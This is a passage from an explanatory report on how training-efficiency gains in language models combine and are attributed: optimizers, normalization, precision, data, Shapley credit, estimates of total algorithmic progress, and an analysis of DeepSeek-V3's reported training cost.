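Gundlach and colleagues began with a small modern Transformer and replaced one part at a time with an older version. They measured each gain at the easy target loss of 5.3. They then built a "Retro" Transformer, close to the 2017 original, that combined four older parts.

| Part | Modern version | Older version | Separate gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation function (the nonlinear step inside each layer) | SwiGLU | GeLU | 1.17× |
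| Position encoding (how the model knows the order of tokens) | rotary | sinusoidal | 1.44× |
| Normalization | RMSNorm, before each block | LayerNorm, after each block | 2.04× (1.87 × 1.09) |
| Learning-rate schedule | cosine | inverse square root | under 1.05× |

The four separate gains multiply to 3.55×, but the modern Transformer was only 1.33× as efficient as the Retro Transformer. Going from the LSTM to the Retro Transformer multiplies either figure by about 6, so nearly all of the shortfall arises among these four gains.

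The size of the shortfall is uncertain because the combined figures come from curves fitted to models of many sizes, while the separate gains seem to come from individual training runs. Gundlach and colleagues note that individual runs give 2.7× for the four parts together and 5.9× for the whole step from the LSTM. The LSTM-to-Retro step is then worth about 2.2×, and multiplying the separate gains gives 7.8×, compared with the measured 5.9×. This still overstates the gain, but by a factor of 1.3 instead of 2.7.

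Only one of the four parts, the learning-rate schedule, concerns optimization, and its separate gain was tiny. Both Transformers used AdamW and the same precision, so evidence on how optimizers and number formats combine with other changes has to come from other experiments.

### Why gains interact

Two changes can correct the same fault. Attention uses separate weights for queries, keys and values, but programs often store all three in one matrix, and Muon then evens out the update across the whole matrix. In *Equal Steps, Unequal Curvature* (2026), splitting the matrix in three lowered the loss by 0.025. NorMuon, a variant of Muon that also rescales each row of the update, lowered the loss by 0.015 without the split but by only 0.004 with it. Together, the two changes lowered the loss by 0.029, less than the 0.040 found by adding their separate reductions.

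Two speedups can also combine to give more or less than the product of their separate gains, depending on whether they affect the same part of the training step. In the earlier example, where matrix multiplication takes 70 percent of a step, FP8 makes the step 1.54× as fast. Better code that doubles the speed of matrix multiplication gives the same gain. Together they make the step 2.11× as fast, less than the 2.37× from multiplying the two gains, because the other 30 percent of the step now takes most of the time. If the better code instead doubles the speed of that 30 percent, it makes the step 1.18× as fast alone and 2.0× as fast with FP8, more than the 1.81× from multiplying.

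Researchers have often tuned one change without the other. *Does Your Optimizer Care How You Normalize?* (Abouzeid, 2026) describes one such case. Derf and DyT replace normalization with a fixed function that squashes large values, which reduces communication between chips. Their inventors had tested them only with AdamW, and the main Muon papers had used only RMSNorm. Abouzeid trained 1-billion-parameter models with every pairing of these optimizers and normalization methods, repeating each run three times.

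| Normalization | Loss with AdamW | Loss with Muon | Muon's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm | 3.883 | 3.322 | 0.56 |
| DyT | 4.201 | 3.541 | 0.66 |
| Derf, published setting | 4.192 | 4.289 | −0.10 |
| Derf, retuned for Muon | 4.248 | 3.511 | 0.74 |

With the published version of Derf, Muon was worse than AdamW. It made the weights grow about twice as fast, which pushed 83 percent of the values in one late layer to the function's limits, compared with 10 percent under AdamW. When one constant was changed from 0.5 to 0.3, Muon had its largest lead in the table. Muon didn't crash with the published version, and the gap appeared only after about 200 steps, so a short trial could have missed it. The sizes of these effects probably don't carry over to full training runs. Abouzeid trained on only about one token per parameter and used Muon without weight decay, and in one run halving Muon's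 learning rate removed most of Derf's penalty.

Learning rates interact with normalization too. *SimpleGPT* (2026) tested QK-Norm, which rescales queries and keys before attention compares them, on a 1-billion-parameter model. QK-Norm helped only slightly at a learning rate of 0.0002 and noticeably more at 0.002. A researcher who adds QK-Norm but keeps the old learning rate will therefore underestimate its benefit, and someone who raises the learning rate without adding QK-Norm may conclude that high rates don't work.

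Learning-rate schedules become outdated when other improvements shorten the run. In *Speedrunning Relational Foundation Model Pretraining* (2026), which concerns models for databases, improvements cut training from 41 minutes to about 5. The schedules were still set for a 45-minute run, so the fastest run finished before the learning rate reached its peak.

Gains from an optimizer and from lower precision should come closer to multiplying, because the optimizer reduces the number of operations and lower precision speeds them up. In *IMU-1*, Grigorev (2026) reports that NorMuon added about 3 percent to AdamW's training time on a 430-million-parameter language model. If FP8 shortened the rest of the step by 35 percent but didn't speed up the optimizer, that overhead would grow to 4.6 percent and reduce the combined speedup by about 1.5 percent. Accuracy is the larger risk because, as noted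 earlier, optimizers can rank differently in 4-bit training.

### Dividing the credit

Suppose a new optimizer, A, gives 1.5× on the old recipe, a normalization change, B, gives 1.4×, and the two together give 1.7×. The share of the 1.7× credited to A depends on the attribution method.

| Method | A | B | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add each change alone to the old recipe | 1.50× | 1.40× | 2.10× |
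| Remove each change alone from the new recipe | 1.21× | 1.13× | 1.38× |
| Add A, then B | 1.50× | 1.13× | 1.70× |
| Add B, then A | 1.21× | 1.40× | 1.70× |
| Shapley value | 1.35× | 1.26× | 1.70× |

Combining the gains from adding each change alone to the old recipe counts their overlap twice, while combining the losses from removing each change alone from the new recipe leaves the overlap out. Removing A, for example, reduces effective compute by a factor of only 1.21, because B still provides the gain they share.

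The errors reverse when changes depend on each other, so testing each change separately against the baseline underestimates the combined gain, and removing each separately from the full combination overestimates it. Suppose A alone gives 1.1×, B alone gives no gain, and both together give 1.5×. Adding each to the baseline predicts a combined gain of 1.1×. Removing each from the combination gives 1.5× for A and 1.36× for B, a product of 2.05×.

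Gundlach and colleagues removed parts from a modern recipe, and the product of the parts' individual effects came out too high. Overlap alone would have made it too low. The modern parts therefore seem to depend on one another, which fits the researchers' explanation that a Model T engine might run worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T. Similarly, a 2017 component may do more harm in a 2023 recipe than it did among the components of its own time.

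Grigorev added four architectural changes one at a time to an AdamW baseline with 70 million parameters, and the separate reductions in training loss added up to 0.047. All four together lowered the loss by 0.053. At an exponent of 0.05 on the total loss, the separate gains multiply to about 1.34× and the combined gain is about 1.39×. The extra reduction is only about 0.2 percent of the loss, not far above the 0.1 percent by which identical runs differ, so it's weak evidence. But it shows why a forecaster shouldn't apply the discount from 21.7× to 7.9× to every list of gains, because gains measured by adding changes to an old recipe can be too small as well as too large.

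Removal tests are still useful for finding parts that no longer help. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had two AI coding agents compete in a version of the NanoGPT speedrun where only the optimizer, the schedule and related settings may change. According to the company's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), the agents kept adding components and rarely tried removing any. A thorough round of removals, with some retuning, saved about 20 steps from a run of nearly 3,000 because some components were hurting the result.

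In a contest's history, each gain is measured on top of the earlier ones, so the gains should multiply to the total. In the main NanoGPT speedrun, METR attributes 6.7× to ideas imported directly from papers or software libraries, 3.0× to adapted ideas and 1.6× to new inventions, which multiply to roughly the total speedup of 31×. Imported ideas dominated the early records, when the code was easy to improve, and inventions became more common later, so a different order might have given inventions a larger share.

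Attributing a difference to its causes in sequence has the same weakness outside machine learning. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026), which is about the forecasts banks make for stress tests and loan losses, points out that a "walk" from old inputs to new ones always accounts for the full difference, but the order in which the inputs are changed can considerably alter each one's share.

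The share of a speedup credited to each improvement depends on the test conditions as well as the order in which the improvements are added. *Decomposing Runtime, Kernel, and Quantization Speedups via a Matched FP16 Intermediate* (2026) times new software for running trained models in FP16, to separate its gain from the combined gain of lower precision and faster low-level code. On a logarithmic scale, the new software accounted for less than half of the total speedup with 32 simultaneous requests and more than half with 64.

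A full factorial test trains every combination of changes, as Abouzeid did, so nobody has to choose an order for adding them. It also shows which changes interact. But n optional changes make 2ⁿ combinations, so four changes need 16 runs and ten need 1,024, before any tuning or repeated seeds.

### The Shapley value

The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, averages a change's contribution over all the orders in which developers could have adopted the changes. Let v(S) be the logarithm of the multiplier for a recipe with the set of changes S. The credit for change i is

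φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of changes in it. The factorial factor is the fraction of all n! orders in which exactly the changes in S come before i. With two changes, there are only two orders. A contributes ln 1.5 = 0.405 when it comes first and ln(1.7/1.4) = 0.194 when it comes second. A's average is 0.300, which corresponds to a multiplier of e^0.300 = 1.35×. B's average is 0.231, or 1.26×.

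Shapley credits add up to the total, but multipliers combine by multiplication, so we need to take their logarithms first. *Compositional RL* (2026), which uses the method to divide credit among cooperating AI models, lists four conditions that only this rule satisfies together. The credits add up to the full gain, interchangeable changes get equal credit, a change that never affects the result gets none, and credits add when two problems are combined.

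Calculating exact Shapley values takes the same 2ⁿ combinations as a factorial test, but averaging over a random sample of orders gives an estimate with fewer runs. Gundlach and colleagues use a rule that needs fewer runs when they total up historical progress. They shrink the logarithm of every separate gain by the same proportion so that the combined gains match the measured total. In the worked example this gives 1.34× for A and 1.27× for B, very close to the Shapley result. The rule would do worse with a longer list in which only two changes overlapped, because it would also shrink the gains of all the others.

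Shapley values divide the credit for past progress, but they don't predict what a change will add to a particular recipe. A developer who already uses B gets 1.21× from adopting A, not 1.35×. The relevant figure for a forecast is the gain over developers' current recipe.

### Why recipe and data gains looked independent

In *Pretraining Progress Is Mostly Coming from Data*, for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel and Han (2026) found much less interaction between model recipes and training data. They took one public recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained one model for each of the 49 combinations, using 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP each time. They then modeled the average score on ten fairly easy tests as the sum of a recipe effect and a data effect, which explained 88 percent of the variance in scores. The other 12 percent includes both interactions and noise, which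 can't be separated with only one run per combination.

Patel and Han's result is compatible with Gundlach and colleagues' because it concerns how a recipe combines with training text, rather than how the parts of a recipe combine with each other. Patel and Han treated each year's recipe as a single package, so the recipe effect already includes any interaction between its optimizer, schedule and normalization. Parts of a recipe act on the same weights and gradients, while better text can plausibly help an old recipe about as much as a new one.

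An additive model can also fit well even when the gains overlap substantially. In the worked example, the logarithms of the four multipliers are 0, 0.405, 0.336 and 0.531. An additive model explains 93 percent of their variance, but multiplying the separate gains overstates the total by 24 percent.

Patel and Han's compute multipliers also overlap. Their separate gains, 12× from data and 3.7× from recipes, multiply to about 44×. When they measured both together, the gain was 1.57× a year, or about 15× over six years.

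When extra computation raises scores more slowly at larger scales, the score gains from two improvements can add in full while their combined reduction in compute is less than the product of their separate reductions. Suppose better data adds 10 points at every budget and a better recipe adds 5. Scores fall by 10 points per tenfold cut in computation down to a tenth of the reference budget, and by 20 points per tenfold cut below that. Better data alone then matches the reference score with 10× less computation, and the better recipe alone with 3.2× less. With both, the model starts 15 points ahead. The first tenfold cut removes 10 of those points and a further 1.8× cut removes the other 5, so the total reduction is 18× rather than the 32× found by multiplying the separate reductions.

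The choice of scale also affects the additive fit. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) divides benchmark gains among computation, shared progress and company-specific methods using log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers, because raw scores would bias the division. A rise from 50 to 60 percent adds 0.41 to the log-odds, while a rise from 80 to 90 percent adds 0.81. Patel and Han fitted raw scores, so their 88 percent might be higher or lower on another scale. Their 15× doesn't depend on an additive fit, so it is a better basis than the 44× for estimating what recipes and data achieved together.

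## What share of past efficiency progress these advances explain

Better optimizers probably account for less than a tenth of the gain in training efficiency since the models of 2012. Efficiency gains multiply, so the optimizers' share is the logarithm of their multiplier divided by the logarithm of the total multiplier. The share therefore depends on the total, and published estimates of the total differ by orders of magnitude.

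### How large the total is

People usually take the figure for total efficiency progress from Ho and colleagues. They collected results for more than 400 language models on three standard text datasets, about 231 of which had enough information to use. They tried around 90 versions of their formula and chose one that predicted held-out results well. They found that the operations needed to reach a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with an interval of about 5 to 14 months. That is an efficiency gain of 2.7× a year, which most people round to 3×.

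Gundlach and colleagues estimate the corresponding gain for 2012–2023 at about 22,000×. That is about ten years of progress at 2.7× a year, whereas eleven years would give 54,000×. Over ten years, the ends of the interval for the annual rate compound to 380× and 17 million×. Versions of the formula that let the scaling exponents vary fitted nearly as well, so the data aren't enough to tell whether the gain was the same at every scale.

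Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, pointed out a more basic problem. Ho and colleagues assumed that all developers had equally good methods in any given year, but some are ahead, and they may choose how much text to train on after seeing how well their methods work. If developers with better methods also train on more text, the fit overestimates the effect of text, and progress looks too slow. If better methods let them train on less text, the fit underestimates that effect, and progress looks too fast.

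Whitfill found both patterns plausible. He tested their effect by generating artificial losses for the dataset sizes and dates in Ho and colleagues' data, with a true rate of progress of 45 percent a year. The estimated rate was 16.5 percent when the correlation between data size and quality of methods was 0.5, and 93 percent when it was −0.5.

One comparison suggests that the published rate of progress is too high. Ho and colleagues estimated that loss falls with the amount of data with an exponent of about 0.04, while controlled experiments give about 0.37. The rate equals the yearly improvement divided by this exponent, so an exponent nine times too small would make the rate nine times too high. Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate because the studies differ in many other ways.

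The correction is too large if taken literally. If it applied to the whole rate, the operations needed would have halved only every six years or so, for a gain of about 3× in ten years. Correcting the 2020 rule for dividing a compute budget gave about that much on its own. Part of the difference in exponents also arises because Ho and colleagues' preferred formula has no loss floor, which makes the fitted exponents smaller. It shrinks the yearly improvement in the same proportion, so the ratio of improvement to exponent hardly changes.

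Later estimates are mostly higher. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that works on AI risk, measures how fast the computation needed to match an existing model falls. It combines estimates of training computation with composite benchmark scores. For each score level, it fits a line through the models that set a new record for the least computation needed to reach that score. For models from 2023 to 2025, the median fitted rate of decline is 16× a year, and a subjectively weighted average is about 60×. MIRI expects about 20× for the following year, with an 80 percent interval of 2× to 200×.

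Catching up to the frontier is easier than advancing it. A developer can train a small model on the output of a stronger one, a technique called distillation, and the usual count leaves out the computation used to train the stronger model. In Epoch AI's newsletter in 2026, Anson Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the original BERT's abilities with 3 percent of its training computation. These estimates also include improvements in post-training, the stages after pretraining, while Ho and colleagues excluded those improvements.

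Ho's best guess for efficiency progress across all stages of training is 10× a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2× to 50×. He finds this hard to reconcile with the models themselves. At that rate, the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 would have brought a roughly million-fold gain, yet the two models' algorithms are not very different. He suggests that better data and a few changes whose benefit grows with scale might explain the gain.

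| Estimate | Years covered | Fall in operations per year | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 2012–2023 | 2.7× | pretraining methods and data |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023 | 2.1× | pretraining methods, extrapolated from small runs |
| Patel and Han | 2019–2025 | 1.57× | public recipes and data, small models |
| Gundlach | 2019–2026 | 1.6× | methods for small models, fixed data |
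| MIRI | 2023–2025 | 16–60× | all training, matching earlier models |
| Ho's best guess, for Epoch AI | recent years | 10× | all training |

The estimates from controlled or documented training runs are the lowest. They avoid the bias Whitfill describes, but they leave out post-training and any methods companies keep secret.

### Rebuilding the total from experiments

Gundlach and colleagues tried to reconstruct the gain by training old and new models themselves. Their models had only 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and the final experiments took three days on eight V100 chips. They compared a modern Transformer, the Retro Transformer and an LSTM on the same text with the same tokenizer.

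The researchers tuned the older methods carefully. For each kind of model, they tried eight learning rates at each of eleven sizes, then fitted a formula for the best rate. They used one LSTM layer because two performed worse. They also removed dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, after finding that it raised the loss of a small LSTM from 5.9 to 6.5.

Most single changes gave less than 2×. Switching from SGD to AdamW gave 1.67×, and Adam and AdamW performed nearly identically. All the tested changes together gave the 7.9× gain over the LSTM described earlier. Multiplying this by rough estimates from other papers, of 2× for mixture-of-experts models, 3× for data and 1.6× for tokenizers, brings the total to about 76×, far short of 22,000×.

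They attribute the rest to some gains growing with scale. The exponent relating loss to computation was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.089 for the Retro version, but only 0.067 for the LSTM. The changes made to the Transformer since 2017 therefore hardly affected the exponent, but switching from the LSTM to the Transformer did. SGD and AdamW had nearly the same exponent, which suggests that the gain from AdamW is a constant factor.

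They extended these curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, and got a total of 3,360×.

| Change | Compute multiplier | Share of the logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to a Transformer sized by the 2020 rule | 352× | 72% |
| Correcting the 2020 rule | 3.7× | 16% |
| All constant-factor gains | 2.6× | 12% |

The two changes that depend on scale therefore explain 88 percent of the reconstructed gain. The remaining 2.6× is close to the product of the 1.33× gain measured between the Retro and modern Transformers and the 2× gain assumed for mixture-of-experts models.

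The main weakness is the extrapolation, which covers almost five orders of magnitude. The earlier range of 485× to 35,860×, which comes from varying the gap between the two exponents, assumes that the curve still matches the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP. Without that constraint, the range is 17× to 2.16 million×, but this wider range is less informative because it includes curves that don't fit the researchers' own data. In every version, the two scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain.

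The estimates have also changed between versions of the study. *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which summarizes an earlier version, attributes 91 percent of the gain at the 2025 compute frontier to the two changes. Ho's article for Epoch AI reports a total gain of over 20,000× at 10²³ FLOP. Part of the difference comes from the larger budget, since a gain that depends on scale rises with the budget.

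*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives an extreme example of how an increase in scale can be mistaken for algorithmic progress. Suppose capability is min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the training computation. If A is 100 and T is 10, capability is 100. Doubling T raises capability to 400. An observer who assumes that capability is A × T would calculate that A had doubled from 10 to 20, although the algorithms had not changed. In this example, better algorithms would not increase capability until T exceeded 100.

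The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers trained with increasing amounts of computation. The models' efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by 63 percent a year, but their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at 2×, so the rate of progress measured against ordinary Transformers is zero.

### Data or algorithms

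A large share of the total may come from better training text. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues that forecasters wrongly label as "algorithmic" any progress that growth in computation doesn't explain. He notes that Qwen3 performs far better than Llama 2 despite having nearly the same architecture and training setup. He attributes this almost entirely to larger datasets that are much closer to the tasks people test. He also cites spending on human-written examples. Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply them, each have revenue of around $1 billion. He counts the Muon optimizer only as "perhaps" one of the minor improvements.

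Millidge presents this as a judgment from experience, without detailed evidence. New datasets and new training recipes are usually introduced in the same model, so comparing released models can't separate their effects. He proposed training models with old and new recipes on both old and new data, using the same amount of compute, and said he would bet heavily that the data matters more.

Patel and Han ran much the same experiment for their Dwarkesh Podcast study and reached the same conclusion. The 12× gain from data and 3.7× gain from recipes given earlier are their results at 10¹⁹ FLOP, going from GPT-2's recipe to OLMo 2's. Data therefore accounts for about 65 percent of the combined gain on a logarithmic scale. The 2019 text was about 9 billion tokens from web pages linked on Reddit with enough upvotes. The 2025 text is a far larger collection, which its makers filtered with a classifier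 trained to predict which text improves a model.

The researchers used five compute budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP and varied the model size at each one to find the best split between model size and training data. Every run used the same tokenizer and batch size, and they repeated most runs with at least three seeds. The learning rate was the main setting they tuned, so they expect the true uncertainty about the recipes to be larger than their error bars show. Some results were odd. For example, the recipe of GPT-NeoX, a 2022 model, did worse than GPT-2's at the largest budget.

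Patel and Han give two reasons why better data might matter less for large models. A small model has limited capacity, so it benefits more from careful selection of text. Developers of frontier models also train on up to 100 times as much text as the most compute-efficient balance of model size and data would use, so they can't discard as much. The gain from model recipes could be larger for large models, since some changes help mainly with long texts or very large models.

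Gundlach doubts that better text explains so much. Karpathy's small GPT-2 model needed under 10 billion tokens of modern educational web text to match the original on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending to a passage. If OpenAI used about 100 billion tokens, Karpathy's model needed around 10× less data. But OpenAI trained the original on the same text many times, and probably on the wrong amount for the model's size. Gundlach estimates that text quality alone gives a gain of only 2× to 4×, and he attributes the rest to how the data was used.

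Repeated passes over the data probably explain little of Patel and Han's 12×. At 20 tokens per parameter, 10¹⁹ FLOP trains a model of about 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens, fewer than the 9 billion available in 2019. The choice of benchmarks is a more serious concern, because most are multiple-choice questions in ordinary English, which favor well-filtered web text. Models trained on the Pile, a 2020 collection that includes computer code, patents and scientific papers, did worse than models trained on the 2019 text.

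The NanoGPT speedrun keeps the training text fixed, so its history shows how the remaining progress divides among methods. Gundlach had the AI model Claude assign each record to one category, such as architecture, optimizer or systems software, and then checked a sample of the labels. Architecture contributed the most. His architecture category includes changes such as new activation functions and extra connections between layers, but not replacing the Transformer.

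The split is approximate because some records combined several changes but received one label. For example, if a record introduced both faster attention code and an improved Muon, one category would get all the credit. The contest may also understate the importance of optimizers, since its best idea may be an optimizer. METR cites Muon as a contribution that spread from the speedrun to frontier-scale models.

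### A bound on the optimizer's share

If better optimizers doubled training efficiency between 2012 and 2023, which is a generous assumption, they would account for 8.5 percent of the reconstructed 3,360× total on a logarithmic scale (ln 2 / ln 3,360 = 0.693 / 8.12) and 6.9 percent of the 22,000× total. The measured gain from SGD to AdamW, 1.67×, accounts for 6.3 percent of the smaller total and 5.1 percent of the larger one.

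The table repeats the calculation for other totals and for a gain of 1.3×, which is within the range found in well-tuned comparisons of Muon and AdamW.

| Total | Size | Share of a 2× gain | Share of a 1.3× gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–2023, from observed models | 22,000× | 6.9% | 2.6% |
| Reconstruction, larger exponent gap | 35,860× | 6.6% | 2.5% |
| Reconstruction, central estimate | 3,360× | 8.5% | 3.2% |
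| Reconstruction, smaller exponent gap | 485× | 11% | 4.2% |
| Tiny models, tested changes only | 7.9× | 34% | 13% |
| From a Transformer sized by the 2020 rule | 9.5× | 31% | 12% |
| Data and recipes together, 2019–2025 | 15× | 26% | 10% |

Uncertainty about the exponents has little effect on the share, which changes only from about 7 to 11 percent across a 74-fold range in the total. The choice of baseline matters more. If the baseline is an early Transformer instead of an LSTM, the 352× factor drops out and a 2× optimizer accounts for nearly a third of the gain. A constant-factor improvement also accounts for a larger share at small scales, where the LSTM's disadvantage is smaller.

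The reconstructed total excludes the gain from SGD to AdamW because Gundlach and colleagues trained the LSTM and both Transformers with AdamW in their scaling experiments. Multiplying the total by a 2× optimizer gain, instead of counting that gain as already included, gives 6,720× and an optimizer share of 7.9 percent.

It is harder to divide the credit between AdamW and the Transformer. Most of the best LSTMs used SGD or RMSProp, a relative of Adam, whereas the original Transformer used Adam. Gundlach and colleagues measured the 1.67× gain with batches of 64 sequences, about 8,000 tokens, because SGD can do well at such sizes. They found it nearly impossible to scale up a Transformer trained with SGD on batches of more than 128 sequences, and Llama 3.1 405B used far larger batches. If the Transformer could only reach such scales with an Adam-type optimizer, both advances share credit for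 part of its 352× gain. The optimizer's share would then exceed the bound, but nobody has measured by how much.

None of these totals covers the newest optimizers either. Muon appeared in late 2024, after Ho and colleagues' data ended, and Gundlach and colleagues tested only SGD, Adam and AdamW. Patel and Han list "optimizer improvements" among the changes in their recipes without naming them. GPT-3, GPT-NeoX, Llama 3 and OLMo 2, which are all among those recipes or mentioned alongside them, were trained with Adam or AdamW. The 3.7× therefore seems to include better settings for the Adam family but no matrix-based optimizer.

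Muon's share of progress since then could be larger because the period is shorter. At 2.1× a year, two years of progress come to 4.4×. On a log scale, a gain of 1.3× from Muon would be 18 percent of that, and a gain of 2× would be 47 percent. At Ho's rate of 10× a year, two years come to 100×, and the shares fall to 6 and 15 percent.

### What the operation counts leave out

None of these totals includes gains from lower precision, because an operation counts the same in any number format. This also applies to Gundlach and colleagues' figures, although they counted operations with a software profiler instead of the 6ND formula.

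Precision instead counts toward the growth of physical computation. Gundlach and colleagues report that, in the 2024 estimates, computation grew by about seven orders of magnitude over the decade and efficiency by a little more than four. Moving to FP16 on tensor cores gave a gain of less than 2×, which is at most 4 percent of the growth in computation on a logarithmic scale. Attributing the full 10× gap between ordinary FP32 and FP16 on tensor cores to precision raises the share to 14 percent, but most of that gain comes from the new circuits. A further 1.26× from FP8, as in the Apertus run, would add just over 1 percent.

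Compute multipliers also miss improvements that make a larger run possible. Patel and Han argue that enabling larger runs was the main contribution of model research, because gradients can explode, memory can run out and training can become too slow as models grow. Gundlach and colleagues note that learning-rate schedules and RMSNorm save few operations but make training more stable and reliable. Even small runs can be unstable. The gradients in Patel and Han's version of GPT-3 spiked suddenly when they trained it on the Pile.

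Suppose an old recipe becomes unstable above 10²⁴ FLOP and a new one works up to 10²⁵, but both reach the same loss at every scale up to 10²⁴. The new recipe's compute multiplier is 1 throughout that shared range. A developer who switches and uses ten times as much compute gets a much better model, and the usual accounting attributes the whole improvement to the added compute.

The 7 or 8 percent figure is therefore a poor measure of how much optimizers and schedules mattered. This doesn't justify raising their compute multipliers, though, because the larger run already counts as growth in physical computation. The value of stability is also hard to estimate, because developers without a given improvement might have managed with smaller batches, lower learning rates or restarts from saved copies of the model. A fair estimate would compare the new method with the best of those alternatives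 at the scale where the old recipe failed, but most researchers can't afford such runs.

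## Why DeepSeek-V3 reported such a low training cost

DeepSeek-V3 is a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. The company reported that training it cost about $5.6 million. V3 matched or beat Llama 3.1 405B on most tests, although Llama took more than ten times as many operations to train. Most of the saving came from V3's mixture-of-experts design, which uses few of the model's parameters for each token. DeepSeek trained V3 with AdamW, so newer optimizers explain none of the low cost.

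### What the $5.6 million covers

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 2.664 million chip-hours for pretraining, 119,000 for teaching the model to handle longer texts and 5,000 for post-training. The total of 2.788 million hours comes to $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. At $4 an hour, the same run would cost $11.2 million.

DeepSeek seems to have calculated its pretraining GPU-hours from a training rate rather than logged them. It gives a rate of 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, which for 14.8 trillion tokens comes to exactly the 2.664 million it reports. Any time the cluster spent idle or restarting would add to this total, though probably only a little, since DeepSeek says it never had to go back to an earlier checkpoint.

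DeepSeek states that the total leaves out earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. The report describes enough of these experiments for a rough minimum estimate. DeepSeek trained models with 2.4 billion and 20.9 billion active parameters with and without each of three techniques: FP8, multi-token prediction and a load-balancing method. If no two tests shared a baseline, these twelve runs took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP by the 6ND formula. That is 19 percent of the main run, or about $1 million at the main run's cost per operation. Failed ideas, tuning runs and salaries would add more.

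DeepSeek also fine-tuned V3 on answers from an internal version of R1, its reasoning model, and the 5,000 hours of post-training probably don't include R1's training. The $5.6 million is based on a rental price for the chips, not the cost of buying and running them. DeepSeek used 2,048 of them for V3, but Amodei pointed to a reported fleet of 50,000 chips of the same generation, according to Maginative's *Anthropic's CEO Defends U.S. Export Controls, Calls DeepSeek's Advances "Expected"*. The $5.6 million is therefore a reasonable estimate of the cost of repeating the final run, but not of developing the model.

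### Checking the operations and the utilization

V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. The 6ND formula gives 6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³), or 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

DeepSeek trained on H800 chips, which have the same peak FP16 speed as the H100, 989 teraFLOP per second, but slower links between neighboring chips to comply with U.S. export rules. Over all 2.788 million chip-hours, the chips could have done 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations, so utilization was about 33 percent. It was just under 35 percent counting only the pretraining hours, which is more consistent because the 14.8 trillion tokens are all pretraining tokens.

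*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by DeepSeek's own engineers, gives a higher figure of about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 222 billion from 6ND. Almost all of the difference comes from the part of attention that 6ND omits. A language model only looks back at earlier tokens, so half of the attention matrix is unnecessary, but some developers count the whole matrix anyway. The table shows the result under each convention.

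| Operations counted | Per token | Pretraining run | Utilization, FP16 peak | Utilization, FP8 peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6ND formula | 222 billion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 35% | 17% |
| With the necessary half of attention | 250 billion | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 39% | 19% |
| With the whole attention matrix | 280 billion | 4.1 × 10²⁴ | 44% | 22% |

All three rows describe the same chips processing 272.8 billion tokens a day. At that speed, 14.8 trillion tokens take 54 days, which agrees with the reported hours.

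The reported hours are also plausible when checked against an outside estimate. At the 30 to 50 percent utilization that Epoch AI considers usual for large runs, 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP would take between 1.8 million and 3.1 million hours on these chips, so the final run can be explained without assuming a hidden cluster.

V3's utilization, at 39 percent, was not exceptional either, since Meta reached 38 to 43 percent with Llama 3.1. The V3 figure already includes any speedup from FP8. If FP8 made the run 1.15 to 1.4 times as fast, as it did for several other teams, the same system would have reached only 28 to 34 percent in BF16.

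V3 therefore cost less to train than Llama 3.1 405B because it needed fewer operations. Llama needed 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 27 million chip-hours at 40 percent utilization. V3 needed about a tenth as many chip-hours. The two models saw similar amounts of text, but Llama used all of its 405 billion parameters for every token.

### How much each technique contributed

Training with fewer operations is more efficient only if the model is as good. On the Pile, V3's base model had a loss of 0.548 bits per byte, about 1 percent worse than Llama's 0.542. If total loss scales as compute to the power −0.05, V3 would need about 1.25 times as much compute to close that gap, and its whole recipe has a compute multiplier of about 9× over Llama's. Measured by benchmarks, the multiplier would be larger, because V3 scored higher on most of them, including 61.6 against 49.0 on competition math problems,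 though it did worse on reading comprehension.

**Mixture of experts.** Most layers of V3 contain 256 small networks, called experts. A router picks eight of them for each token, and one additional expert processes every token. Zhao and colleagues compare V3 with dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. V3 takes about a tenth as many operations per token as Llama 3.1 405B, but 63 percent as many as Qwen2.5 72B, which it clearly outperforms. Their claim that mixture-of-experts models save "an order of magnitude" therefore holds only for the comparison with Llama.

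Neither comparison isolates the effect of the architecture, because the models also differ in data, tokenizer and training settings, and DeepSeek didn't train a dense model on V3's data for comparison. If the architecture contributes 2×, the rough figure that Gundlach and colleagues took from other papers, the remaining 4.6× of V3's advantage over Llama must come from data and other techniques. If the architecture contributes more, they account for less.

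**Load balancing and multi-token prediction.** Routers tend to send too many tokens to a few experts, which leaves some chips waiting for others. Developers usually even out the load by adding a penalty to the loss, but the penalty also pulls training away from predicting text. DeepSeek instead lowers an expert's router score when it has received too many tokens, so the router picks it less often. With multi-token prediction, V3 learns to predict the next two tokens rather than just one, so it learns more from each piece of text.

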